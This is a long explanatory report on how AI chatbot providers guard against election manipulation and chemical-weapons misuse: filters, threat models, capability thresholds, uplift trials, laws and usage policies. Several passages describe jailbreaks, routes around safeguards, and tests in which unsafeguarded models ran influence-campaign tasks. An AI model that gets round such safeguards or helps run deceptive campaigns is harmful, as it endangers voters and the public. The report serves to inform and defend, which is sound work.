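# How chatbot providers guard against election manipulation and help with chemical weapons, and where the guardrails fail

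## Background: where a provider can stop a harmful request

Mass-market chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, are general-purpose AI systems that anyone can use in a browser or app to ask about nearly anything. A system that helps with tax forms and chemistry homework could also write propaganda for fake accounts or guide someone through a step towards a weapon. Providers forbid both in their usage policies, the published rules on what people may do with their products. They enforce these rules with guardrails, which are any measures that keep people from using a chatbot for a forbidden purpose.

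A model-level safeguard is behaviour that the developer trains into the model, such as declining a request. A system-level safeguard is a measure outside the model, such as a filter, a product restriction or an account ban. The two can fail separately. A filter may still stop someone who gets the model to answer, and a provider can update a filter without retraining the model. But the provider's filters and bans don't apply to anyone who downloads a model's parameters and runs the model on their own computer.

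The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, makes much the same distinction between built-in safeguards and additional software. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) adds that no current generative AI system is immune to misuse. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls applied while models run, describes layered controls at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. It also lists details the companies do not disclose, including Google's filter thresholds and a full account of what Anthropic's filters refuse. Most public knowledge of these systems therefore comes from the companies' own descriptions.

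### One message through the service

Suppose a user asks for five short posts, each in a different voice, complaining about the queues at a polling station. On a typical service, this message passes through seven points where the provider can stop it.

When a harmful request arrives, the provider knows when someone opened the account it came from and whether earlier conversations raised flags, but not who is typing or why. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) also mentions defences against fraudulent sign-ups. The provider knows even less when another company's app passes its users' messages to the model through a programming interface (an API). Anthropic lets such companies choose whether to include scrambled user IDs. Without them, the provider sees only one customer, though thousands of people may be using the app, and banning that customer cuts off all of them.

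The input filter comes next. It is usually a classifier, a smaller model that scores text for forbidden content, and it can stop a request before the chatbot answers. But its only input is the request, and the request for five posts reads the same whether it comes from a novelist, an angry voter or a propaganda office.

The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the provider places ahead of the user's message. It changes how the model handles the conversation but does not detect harmful requests. According to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), the company uses the system prompt to include instructions on political neutrality in every conversation on Claude.ai. It can also add instructions during a conversation, for instance when a classifier flags a possible attempt to produce spam.

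The model itself works from the whole conversation, including, for example, a request ten minutes earlier for believable names for fake profiles. It normally lacks the user's other conversations and has no information from other people's accounts. It is also the only part of the service that an attacker can try to persuade. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets it to answer requests its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak works for most questions in a domain.

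OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports how often training alone led the model to respond safely to biology prompts. OpenAI collected difficult prompts from red-teamers (people who deliberately try to make safeguards fail) with PhDs relevant to biosafety. The model gave a safe response to 87.9% of these prompts without help from other safeguards, so the remaining eighth needed another layer of protection.

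The output filter is the layer that checks the answer itself. This helps because a vague question can draw out a dangerous answer, and an alarming question a harmless one. The polling-station posts also pass this filter, because they contain nothing forbidden. The filter can also act too late. OpenAI acknowledged that users of ChatGPT agent might briefly see forbidden biological material in the running summary of the agent's work before the system blocked the final answer, but judged that this material would rarely be detailed enough to do harm.

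The steps so far take seconds or minutes and mostly concern one conversation. A stored log lets the provider compare conversations, and without one there is very little to investigate afterwards. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, from September 2026, explains that the company began keeping data for 30 days with its Claude Fable 5 model because the most sophisticated misuse spreads over many sessions and accounts. Checking each exchange and discarding it at once misses the pattern. Banks, hospitals and other regulated customers found retention hard to accept, so Anthropic let them hold the logs in their own cloud storage.

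The five posts might first look odd in a later review, for example if forty accounts opened in the same week had ordered similar posts for thirty towns. Anthropic uses a model to summarise individual interactions and then analyses the summaries, which can reveal behaviour that breaks the rules only in aggregate. It gives automated influence operations as an example. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that trained staff look at flagged accounts in context because automated systems may pick up a signal without capturing intent. Staff can dismiss the flag, escalate it or ban the user. Review has more context than any other point in the chain, but it happens after the user has received the answers, so a ban can only stop further requests.

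### What a second filter adds

A false positive is a harmless exchange that a safeguard wrongly flags or blocks. Recall is the share of harmful exchanges that the safeguard catches, and precision is the share of flagged exchanges that are harmful. If 100 spam emails arrive and a spam filter flags 120 emails, 90 of which are spam, its recall is 90%, its precision is 75%, and the other 30 emails are false positives. A stricter setting usually raises recall and lowers precision.

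OpenAI has published recall figures for filters on the request and on the result, separately and together. Its *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) gives the figures for forbidden images of all kinds, and its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives those for text about biology.

| Test | Request filter alone | Result filter alone | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Images, standard mode | 77.2% | 87.3% | 96.1% |
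| Images, thinking mode | 47.8% | 76.9% | 87.5% |
| Biology text, GPT-5.6 | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |

The second filter helps in every row, and it helps more when the two filters miss different things. If their misses were unrelated, the pair's miss rate would be the product of the two individual rates. In the first row, 22.8% times 12.7% is about 2.9%, so the pair would catch about 97.1%, which is close to the actual figure. The result for thinking mode is also close (88.0% expected, 87.5% found). For biology, the same calculation gives 98.7%, well above the reported 94.8%, which suggests that the two biology filters miss some of the same things. The comparison is rough because OpenAI does not explain how it combined the biology figures. All three tests used deliberately hard material, and none covered chemical weapons.

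The main threat to any layered defence is that its layers miss the same requests, and OpenAI tries to limit this by training the model's refusals separately from its classifiers. Outside testing suggests that the layers together still let a good deal through. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, tests whether models refuse high-risk biology prompts and answer benign ones. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the best performers refuse over 90% of the high-risk prompts by combining model-level and system-level safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's leading model of July 2026, refused 66% and answered 99% of the benign ones. Its successor showed the usual trade-off, refusing 82.9% of the high-risk prompts but allowing only 95.3% of the benign ones, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

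### Why the two harms call for different defences

Anthropic defines influence operations as coordinated efforts to manipulate opinion or political outcomes through fake personas, fabricated content or deceptive amplification. A filter that reads only the text cannot detect fake personas or amplification, because those depend on who posts the text and how it spreads. It can also miss fabrication, because it cannot check a claim about, for example, the queue outside a polling station. Each item costs little to produce, and most would be lawful and unremarkable if an honest person had written them. The damage comes from the quantity of items and from deceiving readers about their source, and it happens on social networks the chatbot company does not run.

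Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024) also argues that a chatbot's reach is limited because it talks with one user at a time and has no feed in which to promote a post. Elections accounted for under 0.5% of Claude's overall use that year, and for just over 1% in the weeks before the US vote. The company took about 100 election-related enforcement actions worldwide, a low count that is equally consistent with little misuse and with undetected misuse. The argument about reach is also weaker now that AI agents can carry out a series of actions on their own. In early 2026 Anthropic tested whether its models could plan and run an entire influence campaign. With the safeguards removed, two of them completed more than half the tasks, though the company thought a real campaign would still need substantial human direction. With safeguards in place, the latest models refused nearly every task.

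Chemical weapons pose almost the opposite problem to election manipulation. Very few people want one, an attack needs no audience, and a single success can kill many. The worry is uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the AI than with the other tools available to them. Uplift is smaller for people who already have expertise or good reference material, and a fact found in any encyclopedia adds almost nothing. When Anthropic introduced special safeguards for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons in 2025, it aimed them at extended, end-to-end help and explicitly excluded single, commonly available facts such as the formula of a known nerve agent.

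OpenAI reasons similarly. It is less concerned about a single answer getting past one layer, because it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored troubleshooting across many steps, and each step is another chance to refuse or block a request or ban the user. OpenAI calls this a hypothesis. Its estimate that an attacker would need to persist for weeks or months came from a detailed study of how someone might acquire or modify a respiratory virus. A chemical attack involves different and perhaps fewer steps, so the estimate applies to it only loosely.

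When harmful requests are rare, even a fairly accurate filter can flag mostly innocent conversations. In an invented example, 100 of 100,000 conversations about elections serve a manipulation campaign, and a filter catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It flags 90 conversations from the campaign and 1,998 innocent ones, so only about 4% of its flags are correct. Blocking every flagged conversation would mostly affect campaign volunteers, teachers and reporters, while the manipulators rephrased and tried again. If the campaign runs forty linked accounts, an investigator who finds them can shut down the whole operation, and a delay of some days does comparatively little harm. Providers therefore fight election manipulation mainly with rules, product design and investigations, and rely less on classifiers and trained refusals.

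False alarms are at least as much of a problem for chemical weapons as for election manipulation, because real attackers are probably even rarer. But missing a weapons request can be worse, since the harm may be irreversible and a later ban does not take back instructions the chatbot has already given. The content worth blocking is also narrower, and most people never have a reason to ask for it. Providers therefore block weapons requests in real time, in addition to the rules and investigations they use against both harms. OpenAI has said that it tuned its biology filters for high recall, knowing that they would sometimes block safe uses.

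### From election rules to weapons safeguards

The election rules came first. On 15 January 2024, ahead of elections in many of the largest democracies, OpenAI (2024) barred developers from building applications for political campaigning and lobbying, saying it did not yet know how persuasive its tools might be. It also banned chatbots that pose as candidates or governments and applications that discourage people from voting. On 16 February, Anthropic's *Preparing for global elections in 2024* (2024) set out a similar ban on campaigning and lobbying. Anthropic used automated systems to look for misuse, had people review severe penalties such as suspensions, and showed US users who asked about voting a pop-up with a link to a nonpartisan information service.

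Some of these restrictions have since loosened. By April 2026 Anthropic listed creating campaign content among the legitimate requests its models should fulfil, and its rules referred to deceptive campaigns. Providers still send voters elsewhere for facts. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* announces a US partnership with Democracy Works, which runs the service Anthropic chose in 2024.

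In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI began releasing models with special safeguards against weapons misuse. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with classifiers that check both requests and answers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons content. On 17 July, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse and run code, and treated it as highly capable in biology and chemistry. It did the same for GPT-5's thinking model in August. Both companies acted as a precaution, without having established that their models had reached the capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which each has promised stronger safeguards. Anthropic had not yet determined whether Opus 4 needed the higher standard, and OpenAI had no definitive evidence that its model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

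In these announcements, a safeguard labelled "chemical" may mainly target biology. Anthropic trained its classifiers on examples from the whole CBRN range, but OpenAI's monitor for its "Biological and Chemical" category, as described in July 2025, first checked whether a conversation concerned biology, then classified the chatbot's answer using a list of biological threats. A year later, OpenAI described broader safeguards for GPT-5.6, which restricted help with improving methods for modifying a toxin or scaling up a restricted process. The recall figures it published with them were still for biology and cybersecurity.

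## Deciding which misuse to guard against, and how strongly

A company that wants to stop its chatbot from helping with weapons first has to decide which attackers it is trying to stop. A science graduate working alone and a state laboratory would ask different questions, and a filter designed for one may do little against the other. Security specialists describe the attacker in a threat model, which covers who the attacker is, what help they need and how they would try to get it. The company also has to decide how capable a model must be before extra safeguards justify blocking some legitimate work.

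### Anthropic's picture of the attacker

The most detailed public example is Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), published with the release of Claude Opus 4. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is the company's name for the stronger protections it introduced with that model. Anthropic had promised to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" a model's weapons-related abilities, and it now had to turn that promise into protections that engineers could build and test.

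The attacker Anthropic had in mind is a person or group with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, who wants to obtain or make a CBRN weapon and use it. The company consulted SecureBio, the consultancy Deloitte and a workshop organised by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a companion report, the processes involved require a great deal of knowledge and skill, often fail and frequently have at least one bottleneck step. Anthropic therefore assumed that the project would take weeks or months and a non-expert would need dozens of answers.

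That assumption shaped much of the design. Like OpenAI, Anthropic worried less about a single answer getting through than about sustained help, so it concentrated on universal jailbreaks. It was most concerned about "highly effective" ones, which also leave the model's answers nearly as detailed and correct as they would be without safeguards. Both properties are matters of degree, so a jailbreak that works on half the questions and produces vague answers still helps an attacker, but less.

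Anthropic thought the most likely danger was a jailbreak that anyone could find with an internet search. It judged six other routes unlikely: discovering a private jailbreak, buying one, exploiting a trusted customer's exemption from the filters, stealing the model's parameters, using a copy that someone else had stolen, and piecing together help from the answers to harmless-looking questions.

### What the threat model leaves out

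Anthropic excluded single, commonly available facts from its main analysis and provisionally excluded short interactions too. It had some doubt about the second exclusion, because a novice might get a good plan from the chatbot in one sitting and then spend months carrying it out alone. It argued that someone spending months on a project would benefit far more from coming back for advice. That seems right about where most of the benefit lies, but it doesn't show that a single long session would be harmless.

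Anthropic also declined to set a numerical target. Nobody has solid real-world data on how likely AI is to help someone build such a weapon, which would be needed to calculate a tolerable failure rate. The company settled for a qualitative standard of identifying the most likely paths to harm and putting significant obstacles in them. It rejected two stricter readings of its promise, one requiring it to guard against every path, however unlikely, and the other requiring safeguards that never fail. It argued that the burdens of such demands would be out of proportion to their benefits.

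Anthropic's report gives one rough estimate, that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. That would mean at most six to twelve days of access over a sixty-day project. These interruptions would be a real obstacle for an attacker who needs steady help for two months, but would hardly hinder one who needs a single good plan. The strength of the protection therefore depends on how long an attacker needs help, which Anthropic was unsure of. Anthropic also expected most jailbreaks to make the answers worse, which would hinder both kinds of attacker.

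### How much of this applied to chemical weapons

Anthropic's deployed classifiers were at first "focused exclusively on biological weapons", according to a footnote in its companion report, although their training examples covered the whole range of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. The company was considering expanding the classifiers to some other CBRN threats. In a footnote to the announcement, Anthropic explained the narrow focus by saying it believed biological weapons accounted for the vast majority of the risk. It later said it had made biology a major initial focus because of the potential consequences.

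This was a defensible priority, since an infectious agent can spread far beyond the place where someone releases it. But it meant that Claude's new filters did not cover chemical weapons, although its ordinary training to refuse dangerous requests did. Anyone reading "CBRN safeguards" in May 2025 could easily have thought that the filters covered them too. Confusingly, Anthropic's public challenge to break its classifiers used questions about chemical weapons, but it ran on earlier classifiers than the ones the company deployed.

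Anthropic acknowledged that its protection was weaker against threats that need relatively little guidance and against weapons it had not focused on. The filters did not focus on chemical attacks, some of which may also need less guidance than a biological attack.

### Thresholds for stronger safeguards

The table shows how three companies word their capability thresholds. Anthropic's entries come from its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. The others come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* as revised in April 2025 and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* as revised in September 2025.

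| Threshold | Whom the model could help | What it could help them do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons (CB-1) | "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" | Create or obtain, and deploy, chemical or biological weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages" |
| Anthropic, novel weapons (CB-2) | A well-resourced team that would otherwise have to recruit a world-leading specialist | Design and deploy a new chemical or biological weapon |
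| OpenAI, High | "Novice" actors with a basic relevant technical background | Create known biological or chemical threats |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert | Develop a highly dangerous new threat |
| Google, CBRN uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Cause additional harm on a severe scale |

A model also reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it can complete the whole process of making a regulated or new biological threat without human help once connected to the right equipment.

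The companies ask similar questions but measure from different starting points. OpenAI compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic compares it with those available in 2023. A fixed starting year matters because each new model is usually only somewhat better than the last. If a company compared each release only with its predecessor, small improvements could add up to a dangerous ability without any single release crossing the threshold.

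Anthropic's CB-2 threshold nominally covers chemical weapons, but a footnote limits it to weapons whose consequences could match or exceed those of COVID-19. Few chemical weapons could plausibly meet that bar because chemical agents do not spread from person to person, so the lower threshold is the relevant one for chemical weapons in practice.

OpenAI treats all three GPT-5.6 models as High for biological and chemical risk, including Luna, the cheapest, but only the two larger models come with new classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity as it writes. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published in September, announces the company's first Critical rating, for cybersecurity, but gives no separate rating for biology and chemistry.

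Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1, the level at which a model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to synthesise a known weapon. It reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.1 in that model's *System Card* (2026), but judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2. In November it reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.2.

The CB-2 verdicts are getting harder to make. Anthropic called its negative judgment for the earlier Mythos 5 "much less clear" than for previous models, and said that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Under the current wording, significant help isn't enough to meet the threshold, because the model must be able to substitute for the rare specialist. Anthropic (2026) had revised this threshold in May to, in its words, "better track the threat model of concern".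 There may be good reasons for the revision, but relying on these verdicts takes a fair amount of trust in a company that writes its own thresholds, tests its own models and can change the wording between releases.

### What a crossed threshold commits a company to

For models that reach CB-1, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, including classifiers at least as robust as the first ones. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that this commitment holds whatever competitors do. Anthropic also recommends a tougher industry-wide standard, under which developers should make a strong argument that their products will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. It expects to meet that standard at CB-1 but does not guarantee it. At CB-2, it would extend the protections to a wider set of uses and share recommendations for early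 detection with policymakers.

In practice, Anthropic has already gone further than its CB-2 verdicts required. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* reports that the company launched Claude Fable 5, the general-access version of Mythos 5, with almost all biology queries blocked. By then, the company was concerned about people who know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research, as well as science graduates. It cited a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes.

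Anthropic likewise released the general-access version of Mythos 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5, even though it had again concluded that the model was below the CB-2 threshold. A threshold is therefore a poor guide to what users will find blocked, because a company can add safeguards before a model reaches it if the company can't confidently rule out the danger.

### Measuring uplift with a control group

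To find out whether a model helps, researchers need to know how well people do without it. They give the same task to a control group that has ordinary tools, such as internet search, and to another group that also has the model. If the control group averages 30 points out of 100 and the group with the model averages 45, the uplift is 15 points, or a factor of 1.5.

Anthropic used this method in 2025 to test both the model and a jailbreak. It recruited 24 people with scientific or technical backgrounds but no biology experience, and gave them up to 16 hours to write a detailed plan for acquiring an infectious virus. Eight had only internet search, eight had a model without safeguards, and eight had a safeguarded model and a tool that applied a jailbreak developed by an expert. Biosecurity specialists graded the plans.

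The group with the unprotected model did significantly better than both other groups. The group with the jailbreak did about as well as the people with internet search, even though Anthropic gave it an extra day because of technical problems. This suggests that the jailbreak got past the safeguards but damaged the answers so much that little of the uplift remained. But with eight people per group, a modest benefit could easily have gone unnoticed. Anthropic also warned against assuming that other jailbreaks would do the same damage.

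Writing a plan is also much easier than carrying one out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models of mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. This is compatible with the earlier result, because a chatbot may improve someone's written plan a good deal without giving them the practical skill that laboratory work needs.

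I would be wrong to read the laboratory result as reassurance about current models, which are far more capable than those of mid-2025.

It also applies only loosely to chemistry. Making a chemical weapon takes practical skill too, so novices would probably have some of the same difficulties in the lab. But the steps are different, and a trial of biology tasks cannot show how many of them a chatbot would make easier.

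The relevant attackers for novel weapons are experts, so Anthropic tests how much its models help experts. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the latest system card, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results of an exercise in which teams worked on two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and the other about rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days. The equivalent estimate for Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overrate the novelty of small variations on existing work.

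These figures are weaker evidence than a comparison with a control group because they depend on people's estimates of what they or others could have done without the model. Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2, but he wanted to know what score would have counted as crossing it and doubted that the method would catch a sudden jump in advance. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* raises a related concern about how much the verdict on Mythos 5.1 depended on human-intensive evaluations.

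No controlled uplift trial devoted to chemical weapons appears to be public. Both uplift trials that Anthropic lists for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, concern biology, as do the automated weapons tests for Mythos 5.1. Companies rate "chemical and biological" risk together, but most of the published measurements behind the rating concern biology.

### Whether manipulation counts as a tracked risk

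OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework*, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, CBRN weapons and model autonomy. The April 2025 revision dropped persuasion, which OpenAI said it would handle through its rules for model behaviour, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of influence operations.

The revised criteria help explain the decision. OpenAI now tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what was possible before, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. It defines "severe" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An influence operation rarely fits that description, and its effect on voters is very hard to measure.

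When a provider tracks a risk, it tests its models for that risk before release and sets a level that triggers stronger safeguards. Rules and investigations suit a harm that happens mostly outside the chatbot, as election manipulation does. But investigators can act only after someone has started misusing the product, and a country can't easily rerun an election after discovering that a campaign deceived its voters.

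By contrast, Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework added a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches it if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and if this could reasonably be expected to result in severe harm. A model could write convincing posts for hundreds of fake accounts and still fall well below this threshold.

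Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy leaves such concerns to the company's usage policy and other research, but Anthropic does test for them. It introduced an influence-campaign test in early 2026 and ran it again before releasing Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7.

By September 2026 the test appeared to be saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the top for it to distinguish between them. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range associated with "Tier 2", a threshold it has set for harmful manipulation. It classed the result as inconclusive, both because of the saturation and because the test uses simulated targets. A model that fools a simulated voter may not be able to change a real voter's mind.

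Both objections are sound, but they don't settle whether the model has reached the threshold. When Anthropic couldn't rule out that Opus 4 had reached the weapons threshold, it activated stronger safeguards as a precaution. It responded to similar uncertainty about manipulation by recording an inconclusive result. A better test would measure the effect on real people against a control group, as the weapons trials do, though researchers would have to find a way to do that without manipulating an actual election.

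### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning those that could affect society on a large scale. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way for them to show that they comply. Signatories to its safety chapter must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. They must also set the level of each risk they would accept, evaluate their models, put safeguards in place and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

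The code therefore covers both harms. Its description of manipulation includes attempts to distort the beliefs of large populations, and mentions the danger to democratic processes. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all signed, so OpenAI has to assess manipulation in Europe even though its own framework no longer tracks persuasion. Anthropic probably has manipulation tiers for a similar reason, since it keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the EU code and California's law.

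That Californian law, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act of 2025, is much narrower. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The law's list of causes includes expert-level help with a chemical weapon but not election manipulation. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also focuses on catastrophic harm.

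Many US states restrict deceptive AI-generated media about candidates. Those laws mostly apply to the people who make or distribute the material, so in the United States a chatbot company's limits on election content come largely from its own usage policy.

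## Writing the rules: what is forbidden and what stays allowed

Chatbot providers' usage policies differ on whether a campaign manager may use a chatbot to write a thousand personalised emails to voters. OpenAI forbids it, Anthropic allows it if the emails are honest about their content and sender, and Google forbids it only if the aim is to deceive. The companies' policies on chemical weapons differ much less, though one doesn't mention these weapons by name.

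OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) are short, with one line on weapons and another on elections. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is far more detailed, with separate sections on weapons, disinformation, deceptive campaigns and democratic processes. New versions of both took effect in November 2026. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is almost two years older.

| Policy and date | Elections | Chemical weapons |
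| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, effective 20 November 2026 | No "political campaigning, lobbying, foreign or domestic election interference, or demobilization activities" | No "weapons development, procurement, or use", including "CBRNE" |
| Anthropic, effective 12 November 2026 | No "false or misleading information in political and electoral contexts"; no content that falsely appears to come from a candidate or election authority; no use of deception or intimidation to keep people from voting | No use to "design, synthesize, produce, acquire, operate, test, deploy" chemical weapons or their precursors; no work to make chemical agents deadlier or harder to detect |
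| Google, last modified 17 December 2024 | No "misleading claims related to governmental or democratic processes", if the purpose is to deceive | No clause that names them; the nearest covers "instructions for synthesising or accessing illegal or regulated substances" |

Demobilisation means discouraging people from voting. CBRNE stands for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Google's rules don't mention chemical weapons, but this probably makes little practical difference because they forbid help with terrorism, violence and illegal activity in general. Without a specific rule, though, outsiders have less to judge a particular decision against.

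Anthropic has expanded its clause on chemical weapons. The version in force in April, recorded in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026), banned synthesising or otherwise developing these weapons or their precursors, including changes that evade detection or medical treatment. The November version adds testing, deploying and planning to deploy them, and covers changes that make an agent more lethal or longer-lasting. Much of this is probably clarification, since the April version already dealt with the delivery of weapons in general.

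*How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) found that two other large providers, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, had published much less about elections by June 2026. Meta's policy for its Llama models prohibits the "creation or promotion of disinformation", but the company's election statement did not mention safeguards for Llama or its Meta AI chatbot. xAI had no clear election rules, and the *San Francisco Standard* reported that its chatbot readily endorsed candidates.

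### Content, purpose, identity and scale

A rule can depend on the content of a request, the user's purpose, who the user is, or the scale of the activity. Many rules combine two of these.

A content rule forbids certain material no matter who wants it or why. Anthropic's ban on sexually explicit content works this way, and bans on instructions for making a chemical weapon do too, in practice. A filter can apply such a rule fairly directly because most of the information it needs is in the text. But harmless requests often contain the same material. For example, Anthropic's chemical weapons clause extends to precursors, many of which have ordinary industrial uses. A filter that blocked every mention of them would obstruct a lot of lawful chemistry.

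Google's rules depend heavily on the user's purpose. Four of the five items in its section on misleading activities end with the words "in order to deceive", so someone who gives the wrong polling hours breaks the rule only if they mean to deceive people, for example to keep them from voting. This leaves honest users alone, but the provider has to infer the purpose, which the request often doesn't reveal.

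Rules based on identity let a provider allow one user what it refuses another. OpenAI can grant approved partners case-by-case exceptions, and it requires prior approval for national security, law enforcement and intelligence work. Anthropic runs a Life Sciences Verification Program, through which users can apply for adjusted safeguards, and it may write different restrictions into its contracts with some government customers. These arrangements let specialists do their work without giving everyone the same access. They also favour people whose institutions can vouch for them over independent researchers. OpenAI decided against an identity test for campaign messages, and its restrictions apply to every user as well as to official campaigns. Otherwise, a campaign could ask a supporter to generate its messages.

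Scale is easier to observe than purpose. A provider can see that a user has requested hundreds of variants of a message or connected the chatbot to a mailing tool, without knowing the user's motives. OpenAI set a roughly similar limit long before its election rules, noting in its changelog in February 2021 that customers could not build generators of tweets and Instagram posts. Anthropic combines scale with deception by forbidding automated messages to voters "at scale that conceal their artificial origin". A scale rule would be nearly useless for chemical weapons, because one good set of instructions is enough.

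### How OpenAI's campaign rule changed

OpenAI's January 2024 ban on campaigning and lobbying applications covered tools that help plan canvassing as well as tools that flood voters with messages. On 29 October 2025, OpenAI replaced its service-specific rules with a single set for all its products. A copy of its *Usage policies* printed nine days later lists "political campaigning, lobbying" among the forbidden uses. Read literally, this wording barred a campaign's treasurer from asking ChatGPT for help with a spreadsheet.

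OpenAI evidently didn't intend to ban all campaign use. In its 2026 election statement, it described the forbidden activity as creating or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, and said campaigns should be able to use its tools for internal briefings, planning, translation and administration. Bernard noticed that this contrasted with the formal policy, which still banned any use for political campaigning.

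OpenAI's help article *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines political campaigning as generating or distributing written, audio or visual messages at scale that advocate, directly or by implication, for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Campaign staff may use ChatGPT to summarise polls, analyse campaign data, brainstorm slogans and draft speeches that a person will deliver. They may not use it to produce campaign emails, texts or posts at scale, to decide which voter should receive which message, or to run a chatbot that talks to the public. Personalised messages are forbidden even if a person checks each one before it goes out.

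So the rule narrowed from campaigning in general to mass messaging, but the policy's wording stayed broad. The November 2026 version still says "political campaigning" without defining it, so anyone who reads only the policy will misunderstand what a campaign may do. The definition is in a help article, which is also harder to track because OpenAI shows only how long ago it was last updated, while the policy has a dated public changelog.

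### Anthropic's move from campaigning to deception

Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) announced that the company would end its broad ban on lobbying and campaign content. Anthropic had thought the ban appropriate while the risks were unknown, but users told it that the ban hindered policy research, civic education and political writing. From September 2025 it prohibited only political uses that were deceptive, disrupted democratic processes or involved targeting voters.

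In November 2026 Anthropic also dropped its explicit ban on targeting. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, compared the old and new texts and found that the new one no longer has a clause against "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data". Anthropic still restricts the misuse of private information and the use of biometric data to infer people's political opinions. But a campaign that lawfully holds a list of its supporters' interests can apparently now ask Claude to tailor a message to each supporter, which OpenAI forbids.

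The rules on deception became more specific at the same time. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) explains that state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites. The company already prohibited this, but its restrictions were spread over several sections. The new section on deceptive campaigns covers both commercial and political activity. It also covers building or selling tools for these campaigns, which matters because software for managing fake accounts may not mention politics. The section also applies to planting material in the sources that search engines and AI systems use for their answers, if the material misrepresents where it comes from.

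### What each approach protects and what it costs

OpenAI can act against large volumes of campaign messages without showing that any of them is deceptive. This is an advantage because mass personalised persuasion might do harm even if every sentence were true. OpenAI says its limits are meant to give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt to AI.

The rule also restricts honest campaigns, and probably hurts small ones most. A volunteer group might have relied on the chatbot to write to different groups of voters, which a well-funded candidate can pay staff to do. The rule also has some odd results. ChatGPT may draft a speech for a rally of a thousand people but not a personalised email to each of them. OpenAI lists translation as a permitted task, yet a leaflet translated into ten languages for ten communities looks much like a message adapted for different audiences.

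Anthropic allows much more ordinary political speech. It tests whether its models comply with legitimate requests for campaign content and counts a refusal as an error. Its rules directly target lying and false identities, which are what people mostly object to in election manipulation. These rules are also harder to apply. Fake personas are hard to spot from inside a chat, and the clause on misleading political information requires the model and the reviewers to judge claims about candidates and policies. Because much campaign material is selective or exaggerated without being plainly false, a strict reading of the clause would forbid a good part of normal politics, while uneven enforcement would look like bias.

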